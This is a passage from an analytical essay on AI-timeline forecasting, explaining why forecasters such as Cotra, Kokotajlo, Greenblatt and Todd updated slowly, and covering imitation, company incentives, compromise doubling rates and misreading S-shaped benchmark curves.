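If forecasters mainly imitated one another, people in the same circle should hold similar views and revise them together, even when they have different evidence. Some of the record fits this. One team in the persuasion tournament wrote that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus. Deferring can be sensible, but if Metaculus users had also deferred to Cotra, the team counted her opinion twice. The philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*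 (2026) that many people in AI safety and related movements have "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is coming soon.

Imitation seems much weaker between groups. Superforecasters and AI specialists argued for four months without persuading each other, and LEAP's experts still disagree widely. The revisions of November 2026 don't show whether forecasters imitated each other, because everyone was responding to the same METR assessment and would have revised in the same direction even without talking to each other.

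A group's forecast can change because different people answer, but that change would disappear if the same people answered again. Differences in who answered can't explain why Cotra, Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Wiblin changed their minds, and they explain little of the researchers' 13-year shift. They are a bigger problem for government reports and academic panels, whose contributors change almost completely between editions.

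AI companies have an interest in predicting early dates, because expectations of powerful AI attract investors and staff. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The companies' interest can make their own forecasts too early, but it doesn't explain why independent forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier in 2025 and 2026, because it stayed much the same throughout. Political interests did change with the 2024 US election, but the new administration changed policy without publishing a new date for AGI.

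### Why slow updating recurs

Other forecasters may share Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between the old and new rates of progress. Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days is 5.6 months, and Kokotajlo was using 5.5 months until April 2026. Both fall between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and its recent one of four. Either figure could arise without a deliberate compromise, because a straight line fitted to data from before and after a change in the rate has a slope between the old and new rates.

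Over a year, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold at the old rate, 8-fold at the new rate and 4.5-fold at the compromise rate of one doubling every 5.5 months. The compromise is reasonable when both rates seem equally likely, but repeating it every year is not, because new results can favor one rate. If the first year's results are five times as likely under the new rate as under the old one, the probability that the new rate is right rises from 50% to 83%.

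Todd's other mistake, reading benchmark scores in percentage points, leads to large errors because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model gets 2% of problems right, and the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) double every six months. After six months the score is 3.9%. Someone who expects another 1.9 points every six months will forecast about 15% after three and a half years, but the score will be 72%. Near the top the curve flattens, and the same reasoning makes forecasts too high. That may be part of why the AI Digest respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench, which was already past 50% when their survey opened.

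Forecasters also risk embarrassment if they expect too much. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many people accused him of believing company hype, though he now thinks he underestimated progress. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the coming advances in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

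Cotra said she had an incentive to revise her dates slowly, because larger changes would make her earlier views look less reasonable. But she also faced social pressure to move her dates earlier, because her friends and colleagues constantly told her they were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She admitted that she had been less curious than she should have been about the arguments of people who expected AI to take longer.
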